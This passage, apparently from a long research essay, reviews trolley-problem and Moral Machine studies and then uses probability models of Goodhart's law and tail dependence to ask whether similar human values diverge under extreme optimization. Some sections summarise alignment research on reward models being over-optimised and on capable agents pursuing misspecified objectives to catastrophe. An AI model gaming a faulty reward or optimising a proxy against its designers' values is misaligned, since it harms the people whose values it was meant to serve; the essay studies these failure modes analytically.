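People judged the man and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point difference in the second column is not statistically significant. Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers, even though every robot has a designer and the same people live or die. Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or that people object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. The evidence is moderate. If there were no real difference between the plain robot and the programmed one, a drop in permissibility at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and several of the other comparisons are not statistically significant. All the participants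 were American.

A more familiar setting can also change the pattern. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that the effect of the acting person's role on judgments reversed when they moved the structure of a standard trolley problem to a more familiar context. This makes it harder to extrapolate from trolley cases to other choices, including extreme ones. Bartels (2008) likewise warns that studying only trolley problems may limit how far the conclusions generalize.

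### Raising the number of lives

The simplest way to make a sacrificial dilemma more extreme is to increase the number of people saved by killing one. People might then agree more, because at some point refusing to kill one person looks absurd, or less, if some hold that killing is wrong however many lives it saves.

Nichols and Mallon (2006) found in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* that people distinguish between breaking a moral rule and doing something wrong all things considered. So someone can approve of a sacrifice when it saves enough people and still believe that it breaks a rule. In the mine train experiment, 89 of the 1,002 participants similarly said that the train should be diverted but that diverting it was impermissible.

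In *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level*, participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save fifteen than to save five, in both the switch and the footbridge case. The increase did not differ significantly between the cases, so there is no evidence that tripling the number of lives saved closes the gap between them. In *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Bonnefon and Trémolière (2014) went up to 500 lives and had participants answer under time pressure or while occupied with another mental task. Approving of a sacrifice to save five people is thought to take mental effort, but approving of one to save 500 could be effortless.

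*Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports approval at four increasing numbers of lives saved. The last column below, calculated from its figures, gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants would make the same choice, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a share p would act.

| Lives saved | Judge the sacrifice acceptable | Would do it | Two people make the same choice |
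|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 38% | 30% | 58% |
| More | 42% | 40% | 52% |
| More still | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| Most | 50% | 58% | 51% |

As the stakes rose, people moved from leaning against the sacrifice to being almost evenly split, so they agreed less. If approval kept rising past half, agreement would start to recover. The figures are averages over several dilemmas, so agreement on any single one may be higher.

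A simple model accounts for this. Suppose each person has a threshold, the smallest number of lives saved for which she would approve of killing one person. Everyone disapproves when the number is below the lowest threshold and approves once it reaches the highest. In between they disagree, most of all when the number has passed half of the thresholds. If Anna's threshold for pushing the man is 3 and Ben's is 10,000, both disapprove of pushing him to save two people and approve of it to save a million, but they disagree about five or 500. They can still rank the cases in the same order, as long as each has a lower threshold for the switch than for the footbridge.

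Someone who would never kill an innocent person has no threshold, so she will refuse however many lives the killing would save. *Moral judgment reloaded* makes this point about purely deontological judgment and offers dilemmas that go up to "thousands" of people. Whether agreement eventually becomes nearly complete or stops well short of that depends on how many people judge this way. The experiments here don't settle that question, since the highest exact number among them is 500 and the abstract that reports it does not give the share of participants who approved.

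Even complete agreement about a million lives would cover only one kind of extreme case. Anna and Ben both count saving more lives as a reason to act, so raising the number strengthens a reason they already share. An agent with enormous power would also have to decide what those million lives should be like, and Anna and Ben could disagree widely about that even if they agreed about the trolley at every number.

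## The Moral Machine: shared directions, different weights

Trolley experiments change only one or two features of a dilemma at a time, so they provide little evidence about how people weigh many considerations at once. The Moral Machine, the website that hosted the 42-country trolley study, mainly collects choices that require such weighing. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions about self-driving cars by people in 233 countries and territories.

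### How the dilemmas work

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor has to click on one of the two outcomes and cannot answer that they are equally bad.

The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six are the characters' species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three are which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve focus on the character attributes, two for each, and vary the other three attributes at random. The last dilemma is completely random. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless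 person, a dog and a cat.

To measure how much an attribute matters, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters who didn't, averaging over everything else that varied. For age, the difference was 0.49. In every age dilemma, visitors chose between sparing a younger group and an older group of the same size, so they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. For staying on course rather than swerving, the difference was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

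Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The table shows how far each effect varied across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The ranges are approximate readings of a plot in the study's supplement, and the last column converts them into the share of decisions that spared the favoured group.

| Preference | Effect across countries | Share of decisions |
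|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
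| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

Countries almost always prefer the same things, but to different degrees. Even the preference for sparing women, which is close to zero in some places, holds in nearly all countries. Awad and colleagues also split the 492,921 people who completed a demographic survey by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these splits produced two groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

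Individuals agree much less than countries do. Visitors spared the older group in about a quarter of age dilemmas, so two randomly chosen visitors facing the same dilemma might make the same choice only 62% of the time. The true figure is higher if some age dilemmas are much easier than others.

### Three clusters

Awad and colleagues then used an algorithm to group the 130 countries by the similarity of their nine effects, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

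The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and strongest in the Southern. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The clusters barely differ on sparing pedestrians over passengers, or people who cross legally over people who don't.

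Differences in weight are easy to mistake for differences in direction. People in a group of Asian countries preferred to save the young over the old, but less strongly than people elsewhere. Fleischfresser, in a magazine article about the research, *How morally egalitarian are we?*, reported that they preferred to save older people.

The clusters broadly follow known cultural differences. The further a country is culturally from the United States, on a measure based on the World Values Survey, the further its Moral Machine preferences tend to be from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. People in individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives and on youth, and people in countries with more economic inequality put more weight on social status. But the match is loose, as Awad and colleagues found when they used the algorithm to make nine clusters and compared them with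 nine cultural groups from the World Values Survey's map. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, which is far better than chance, but Vietnam and Tunisia were clustered with the United States and Britain.

The method also exaggerates some differences. Before clustering, the researchers rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries. A country with an unusual view of swerving therefore counts as just as distinctive as one with an unusual view of pets, although the first effect varies by less than a tenth and the second by about four tenths.

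### Who answered

As in the trolley study, the participants were volunteers, and those who gave demographic details were mostly young, male and college-educated. Awad and colleagues reweighted only the American answers, to match the country's population by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting helps only if, for example, the elderly women who visited the site think like those who didn't.

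Such a sample may again make countries look more alike than they are. But chance can make them look less alike, because some countries had barely more than 100 respondents. If 101 people answer two age dilemmas each, the standard error of the age effect is about 0.06. Two such countries could easily differ by 0.1, half the range in the table, by chance alone. The largest country in the analysis had 448,125 respondents, so chance has almost no effect on its figures.

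### What the weights mean

The effects don't measure how visitors trade one factor against another. In the age dilemmas both groups are the same size, and in the number dilemmas the larger group is a copy of the smaller one with extra characters added. Visitors can face a choice such as two children against three pensioners only in the one fully random dilemma per session. So age and number effects of about 0.5 each don't imply that being young is worth one extra life.

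Suppose that people in one country count a pensioner as 1 and a child as 1.8, while people in another count a pensioner as 1 and a child as 1.3. Both would spare two children over two pensioners, and three pensioners over one child. But given a choice between two children and three pensioners, the first country would save the children (3.6 against 3) and the second would save the pensioners (3 against 2.6). The two countries would look similar in dilemmas that varied only age or only number, and their disagreement would appear only when the two considerations conflicted.

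The sizes of the effects also depend on which dilemmas the website generates. In almost all gender dilemmas, for instance, one group is entirely male and the other entirely female. Awad and colleagues expected that adding an equal share of dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, because those attributes could not decide the new cases. They expected the effects of legality, being in the car and staying on course to grow. So the finding that age matters more than crossing legally is partly a result of the mix of dilemmas. The differences between countries depend less on that mix, since visitors everywhere faced the same one.

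### The option to treat people equally

Most people would probably object to a car that deliberately targets men. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine finds a preference for unequal treatment because it doesn't let participants choose equal treatment.

In a survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, half had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save, as on the Moral Machine. Their answers were very similar to those of Moral Machine visitors. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so when the two groups were men and women. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

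In another survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, objected to the wording of the answers. The first two described killing one group to save another, while the third described only treating lives equally. They wrote that the third could just as accurately have described a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection and asked another 843 Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status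 (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and on legality 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

The reply by Awad and colleagues also presented previously unpublished data. After answering 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to state how much each attribute should matter. They could put a slider in the middle to treat both groups equally. The table compares the three ways of asking.

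| Attribute | Forced choice | With an equal-treatment option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the younger | About 80% for equal treatment | Save the younger |
| Legality | Save the lawful | Depends on the wording | Save the lawful |
| Social status | Save higher status | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Gender | Save women | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
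| Fitness | Save the fit | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

The sliders are better evidence than the forced choices of what people endorse. But each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Still, visitors who had tended to spare executives over homeless people often moved the status slider to the middle, so they were able to reject a preference when they saw it.

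People prefer to save more lives however the question is asked. Their preferences about age change with the method, and nobody has shown which method gets closer to what people really think. Awad and colleagues say the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have yet to solidify. If so, some of the apparent agreement between countries on age may come from people responding to a forced choice in similar ways, and people may have no settled view on whom to save even in a car crash.

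Most of these answers can also be consistent with each other. Someone who believes that a car should ignore gender can still choose to spare the woman when the website forces a choice, because a slight inclination is enough to break the tie. The same person would object if anyone made that inclination a policy. Forced choices record which way people lean, but they can't distinguish a slight inclination from a conviction.

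### Turning votes into a rule

An automatic system that always takes the highest-scoring option erases that distinction. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. They meant it for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

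The system describes each outcome as a list of numbers, such as how many victims there are and how old they are. It estimates a weight for each number from a person's choices, and the weighted sum is the outcome's score. This score is a value function in the sense used so far, and the system adds randomness to it because people are not perfectly consistent. The chance that someone prefers outcome A to outcome B is Φ(score of A − score of B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A scores 0.66 higher, they prefer it about 74.5% of the time, and if it scores 1.28 higher, about 90% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues point out about a related system that choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean the young patient is worth nine times as much.

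The system then averages everyone's weights into a single set. In a dilemma, the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their model this outcome would win or tie under most common voting rules, so the car doesn't have to simulate an election.

A 53% preference for staying on course thus becomes a rule that the car follows whenever the outcomes are otherwise equal. If the average weight on being a woman is even slightly positive, the car will always spare a woman over a man when nothing else differs, although nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted it to ignore gender.

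Averaging also gives minorities less than their share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse a population of two groups, where the members of each group share the same weights. They treat each set of weights as an arrow and assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of cases on which the two groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's.

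The table applies their model to a minority of 30%.

| Share of cases on which the groups agree | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 83% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 17% | 13% |

Averaging is close to a proportional compromise when the groups mostly agree. It becomes much less proportional as they disagree more, which is when the minority most needs a compromise. Feffer and colleagues show that if people can also exaggerate their views to influence the average, the result either never stabilizes or gives the majority its way in every disputed case.

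The assumption about directions matters for moral agreement in general, because everyday choices don't differ in every possible direction. If most of them depend on considerations that both groups weigh similarly, the groups can agree almost all the time even when their arrows are far apart. A new kind of choice could then reveal much more disagreement.

### Cases unlike the ones people voted on

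Noothigattu and colleagues designed their system to cover all possible outcomes, including ones that no voter saw. It always produces an answer, but that answer may have little to do with what the voters thought.

Anything missing from the list of numbers has no influence. Most people would want this for race, which the Moral Machine left out. But the website also treated every death as certain, so its votes contain no information about whether to accept a small risk to five people to avoid certain death for one. The designers would have to add their own rule for this.

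Even the attributes on the list cause problems outside the range that people voted on. Two different rules could apply to dilemmas that involve only humans and dogs. The first saves as many humans as possible and counts dogs only to break ties. It resembles the 2017 position of a German government commission on automated driving, which gave human life top priority over animal life. The second adds up a score that counts each dog as a hundredth of a human.

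Because no group on the Moral Machine has more than five characters, the two rules give the same answer in every such dilemma the website can produce. Five dogs are worth only 0.05 under the second rule, so they never outweigh a person. Forty million votes on these dilemmas could not show which rule people hold, and neither could any larger number. But with 101 dogs against one human, the first rule saves the human and the second saves the dogs.

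Noothigattu and colleagues chose a weighted sum to keep their illustration simple, and say that more complicated formulas would also work with their approach. A different formula might give dogs a value that levels off as their number grows, or no value at all when a human is at risk. The designers could not use the votes to choose between these formulas, since all of them can fit what people said about five dogs or fewer. The choice makes little difference on the road, where a car will hardly ever meet 101 dogs, but it would make a large difference for an agent that could decide how many dogs and people there will be.

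## How two similar rankings part at the top

The two rules for weighing dogs against humans fit every Moral Machine vote but give opposite answers at 101 dogs. More generally, we can use probability theory to calculate how often two people with similar values would choose different options from a large pool, and how much each would lose if the other chose. The results range from harmless to disastrous, and depend less on how well the two people agree about ordinary options than on what their largest disagreements look like.

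### Normally distributed scores

Suppose Mr. Red and Ms. Green each score every option in a very large pool. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation r between them is 0.9.

If Red and Green compare a random pair of options, they prefer the same one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. This follows from a theorem about Kendall's tau, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2020) give tau as (2/π) arcsin r. At r = 0.9, Red and Green agree on 86% of pairs. To agree on 99.9%, the figure Alexander used as an illustration, they would need r = 0.999995.

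When Green picks her favourite out of n options, its expected score rises slowly with n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this score as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01 of the true value of 4.86 for a million options. Red's score for any option is 0.9 times Green's plus a random part that averages zero, so on average he gives her favourite 0.9 times the score she does.

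| Options in the pool | Green's score for her favourite | Red's average score for it | Red's loss compared with his own favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 5.80 | 0.64 |

Two people with similar rankings will usually have different favourites. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which a 50% chance of a shared favourite requires a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 options and 0.91 with 100. As the number of options, n, grows, the chance falls towards 1/n, the same as for two people with unrelated scores. The paper describes a shared favourite among a million options as "near-impossible" even at a correlation of 0.95. That seems too strong, since a rough calculation gives a chance of about one in three at 0.95 and one in five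 at 0.9.

But Red loses little if Green chooses. Only about six of the million options rank above one that he scores at 4.38, and his score for Green's favourite keeps rising as the pool grows. So in this model two people almost never agree on the best option in a huge pool, but each would still be very happy with the other's choice. If moral disagreement were like this, Alexander's argument would establish very little.

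### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the chance that an option in Green's top fraction is also in Red's, in the limit as that fraction shrinks to zero. For normal scores, this limit is zero whenever the correlation r is below 1, but the chance approaches it slowly. At r = 0.9, an option in Green's top 1% has about a 54% chance of being in Red's top 1%, and an option in Green's top millionth has about a 26% chance of being in Red's.

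The t distribution behaves differently from the normal. It has a similar shape but heavier tails, so extreme values are more common, especially when its degrees of freedom parameter is small. Joint t scores can be produced by multiplying each option's two correlated normal scores by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. Options with a large factor have high stakes for both people.

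*Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the tail dependence of a joint t distribution with ν degrees of freedom as

2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r))),

where T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and r = 0.9, this comes to about 0.63. However small a top fraction Green picks from, her choice has at least roughly a 63% chance of being in the same top fraction for Red. The same formula with −r in place of r gives the chance that one of her most extreme favourites is among his most extreme horrors, which is about one in 5,000.

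According to *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, the t distribution has positive tail dependence at every correlation above −1, and there is no general relation between correlation and dependence in the extremes. The theorem about Kendall's tau also holds for the t distribution, so with r = 0.9, Red and Green agree on the same 86% of random pairs whether their scores are jointly normal or jointly t. However many ordinary pairs they compared, they could not find out whether their tail dependence is 0 or 0.63.

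Tail dependence concerns only ranks, so it doesn't measure how much Red would suffer from Green's choice. When their scores are jointly normal, tail dependence is zero, yet Red still does very well under Green's choice.

### When the disagreement itself has heavy tails

The normal model makes large disagreements extremely rare. At r = 0.9, the part of Red's score that Green's doesn't predict has a standard deviation of 0.44, and that part exceeds 2 for only about two options in a million.

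Suppose instead that each person's score for an option is the sum of two parts. The first is standard normal and the same for both people. The second is independent of the shared part and of the other person's second part, and it exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)² for any x above 0.1. It is larger than 1 for only 1% of options, so it rarely matters in everyday comparisons. Red and Green would agree on about 95% of random pairs, more than in the normal model.

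| Options in the pool | Largest shared part, on average | Largest idiosyncratic part, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 100 |

As the number of options grows, Red's benefit from Green's choice first rises and then almost disappears. With a hundred options, Green mostly selects for the shared part, so Red benefits. At around a thousand, the idiosyncratic part matters about as much as the shared part. With a million, Green's favourite is nearly always the option with the largest idiosyncratic part. Its shared part is only about 0.03 above average, so Red likes it hardly any better than an option drawn at random.

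The result reverses if the shared part has the heavier tail. For example, if the shared part exceeds x with probability (1/x)² and the idiosyncratic parts are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest shared part among a million options is about 1,000. The idiosyncratic parts are tiny by comparison, so Red and Green nearly always choose the same option.

People plausibly share some values that can reach extreme levels, such as sparing billions of people from torture. They may also have unshared values that can reach extreme levels, such as Alexander's eternity of hymns. I think the probabilistic version of Alexander's argument depends mainly on which kind can grow larger, and agreement about stealing or visiting the sick provides almost no information about that.

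### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases. They write the measure being optimized as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If Green chooses, M is her score and G is Red's. They keep only the top fraction of options by M and calculate the correlation between M and G among them. Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation falls to about zero as selection gets stricter, so that further selection is useless for the goal. It is strong if the correlation becomes negative, so that further selection is harmful.

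In most of their results the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and the outcome depends on the tails.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Very weak form: the correlation fades extremely slowly |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | Weak form: the goal rises and then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | Strong form: the goal rises and then drops back to where it began |
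| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | No Goodhart effect: the correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Strong form: the correlation becomes negative |

The idiosyncratic part in the example follows a power law, meaning the chance that it exceeds x falls like a fixed power of 1/x. These theorems require the discrepancy to have a finite variance. The example narrowly misses that condition, but the mechanism is the same.

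Even a discrepancy that is independent of the goal value can make the correlation between measure and goal value negative among options with high measures. To reach a given cutoff on the measure, an option with a low goal value needs a larger discrepancy than an option with a high one. Under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the more the actual discrepancy tends to exceed it. So among the options that reach the cutoff, those with the highest measures tend to have lower goal values.

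The two rankings can diverge early. When the goal has fixed limits and the discrepancy follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between the goal and the measure. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to other distributions. When the goal also follows a power law, selection becomes counterproductive much later, and when the goal and discrepancy are both normal, with a correlation of 0.99, selection stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

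Selection can do much more harm if the size of the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal but has its thickest tail where the goal is most negative. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user who slowly gets hooked on whatever it shows. They drew 100,000 versions of the system and scored each with a measure that underestimates how addictive the content is. The correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version that ranked highest on the measure scored only 986 on that goal. This is a toy model, as they acknowledge, but unlike the independent cases, it includes the effect of the choice on the person whose satisfaction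 is at stake.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. They find that if the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, dependence between the two changes how fast the goal rises but doesn't stop the rise, which is their benign form of Goodhart's law. Red and Green's normal scores are an example, with Red getting 0.9 for every 1 that Green gets.

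Dependence matters more when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. In one example, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small, and strict selection drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. So the outcome depends both on how heavy the tail is and on whether the things Green values enormously come at Red's expense.

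The earlier paper defines the weak and strong forms by the correlation, while Majka and El-Mhamdi define them by where the goal ends up. With an independent power-law discrepancy, a bounded goal drops back to its starting point, which is strong by the earlier definition and weak by the later one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar divide in language model training. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, hoping to prevent the worst results of optimizing a faulty score. If the errors in the score have light tails, loosening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. If they have heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

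### How bad a random outcome is

In the heavy-tailed example, Green's choice is about as good for Red as an option drawn at random. Whether Red should be alarmed depends on what a random option is like. He loses little if the options are holiday destinations, but if they are all the ways to arrange the matter in the solar system, almost every one of them kills him.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build this difference into a formal model with two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's values. Such an agent achieves little, so the world stays roughly as it is. In their example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there. The second is the result when a very capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to those values. A superintelligent robot with a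 random objective, for instance, would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume the second baseline is far worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

They then prove a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain about the designer's values to avoid catastrophe. The bound is the product of two factors, one that grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer and another equal to 1/p. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might be in, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unavailable. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a random objective achieves about 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits,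 or half a gigabyte.

Applied to two people, the theorem would concern how much information Green's values contain about Red's, which could be a great deal because they share so much biology and upbringing. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That is hard to believe of human values, since if Red likes a world full of healthy children, he will probably like a slightly different one. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with identical value and argue that the required information would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of similarity to future work. I take the theorem as a precise statement of how optimization can be catastrophic, but as weak evidence about how human values would fare.

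They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information above zero, some objective containing no more than that amount beats the uninformed baseline. This holds provided that the optimization is gentle enough and that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

### Four mechanisms and the rail map

The cases with Red and Green all involve a growing number of options from the same population. A powerful agent could also create options unlike any that people have judged before, which is a different problem.

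Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can fail:

- Regressional: an option with a very high proxy score probably owes part of it to luck, so its true value is likely to be lower. This is the effect Lewis described, and it is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy.
- Extremal: selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
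- Causal: acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. If a government uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills and builds a great many, the windmills themselves slow the wind.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy for their own purposes. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras.

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. *Embedded Agency* suggests handling it with Bayesian reasoning, which here means expecting less from a high score. Red can do this by multiplying Green's scores by 0.9, which gives him a realistic idea of what he will get but doesn't change which option ranks first.

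Alexander's rail map matches the extremal mechanism. Regressional failure can't explain the believer's horror at the utilitarian's favourite universe, because Red's opinion of Green's favourite improves as the pool grows. An independent heavy-tailed discrepancy can't explain that horror either, because it leaves Red with something like a random draw. One person's utopia can be systematically terrible by the other's standards only if their values conflict in the region that the optimization reaches.

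Let x be the amount of security in a society, and suppose Green values it at x while Red values it at x − x²/1000. In ordinary life x lies between 0 and 10. At x = 10, Green's score is 10 and Red's is 9.9. Within this range both prefer more security to less, so they agree on every pair of options, and the correlation between their scores is almost exactly 1. They continue to agree up to x = 500, after which Red's score falls as Green's keeps rising. At x = 1,000 Red considers the society no better than one with no security, and at x = 10,000 his score is −90,000.

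Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure model insufficiency. A simple formula fits the observed range because the terms it leaves out are small there, but selection moves to where they are large. They contrast this with a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. Alexander's believer could be an example of either. He may always have had a slight distaste for pleasure without worship that never affected a decision, or he may apply a different principle once no people are involved.

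*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If Red and Green collect more ordinary examples, they can estimate r more precisely, which helps with new options of the same kind. But they can't learn about the x² term unless their examples extend far enough for its effect to show.

### The shape of human disagreement

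To apply any of these results to people, we would need to know how their scores for extreme outcomes are jointly distributed, which can't be derived mathematically. The correlation of about 0.9 that Schwartz and Bardi found between nations' value ratings is not a substitute for r in the formulas, because it was measured across ten types of values rather than across outcomes. Two nations could rate benevolence and power identically and still rank possible futures very differently.

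The correlation r between two rankings isn't well defined until we specify which options are in the pool and how common each kind is. The Moral Machine website's designers made that choice. For possible futures there is no obvious choice, and adding a million variations on the eternity of hymns would change both r and the tails.

Statisticians can estimate dependence in the extremes from data, and Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, compare the strengths and pitfalls of several methods. All such methods need information about the tail, from extreme observations or an assumption about its shape. Insurers have records of past storms and floods, but nobody has a record of people's considered verdicts on a few thousand rearranged galaxies. If people have no settled views about such things, there may be no joint distribution to estimate.

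Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that because nobody can write down the true goal for an AI, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy between that goal and its proxy, or predict when further optimization becomes harmful. They regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default, because a proxy leaves many features of the world unconstrained and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

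Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues measured some reward models and found their tails consistent with light-tailed error, although they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and could appear in future sources of reward. When the disagreement is between people, Green, unlike a hastily written formula, cares at least a little about most of the things Red cares about, so fewer features of the world are left unconstrained. How much protection this gives depends on how she trades those things off when resources are too limited to have all of them.

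## How small differences in priorities grow when resources are limited

Suppose Red and Green care about the same two goods, happiness and beauty. If a is the amount of happiness and b the amount of beauty, Red's value function is f = 2a + b and Green's is g = a + 2b. Red would give up two units of beauty for one more unit of happiness, while Green would give up only half a unit. Both welcome any change that increases both goods. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses these functions to show how an agent can care about everything people care about and still make choices they dislike.

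How much Red loses if Green decides depends on the feasible set, which contains all the combinations of goods that the available resources allow.

### Straight and curved limits

Suppose a + b ≤ 1 and neither amount can be negative, so each unit of resources produces one unit of either good. Green gets 2 points per unit of beauty and 1 per unit of happiness, so she spends everything on beauty. Red's score is then 1. He could have had 2 by spending everything on happiness, so Green's choice gives him 50% of his maximum.

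If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1, the feasible combinations fill a quarter circle, and the more there is of one good, the more of the other must be given up to add another unit. Green's best point has the two goods in the same ratio as her weights, at a = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and b = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. Red scores 2 × 0.45 + 0.89 ≈ 1.79 there. His own best point is the mirror image, where he scores √5 ≈ 2.24, so Green's best point gives him 80% of his maximum.

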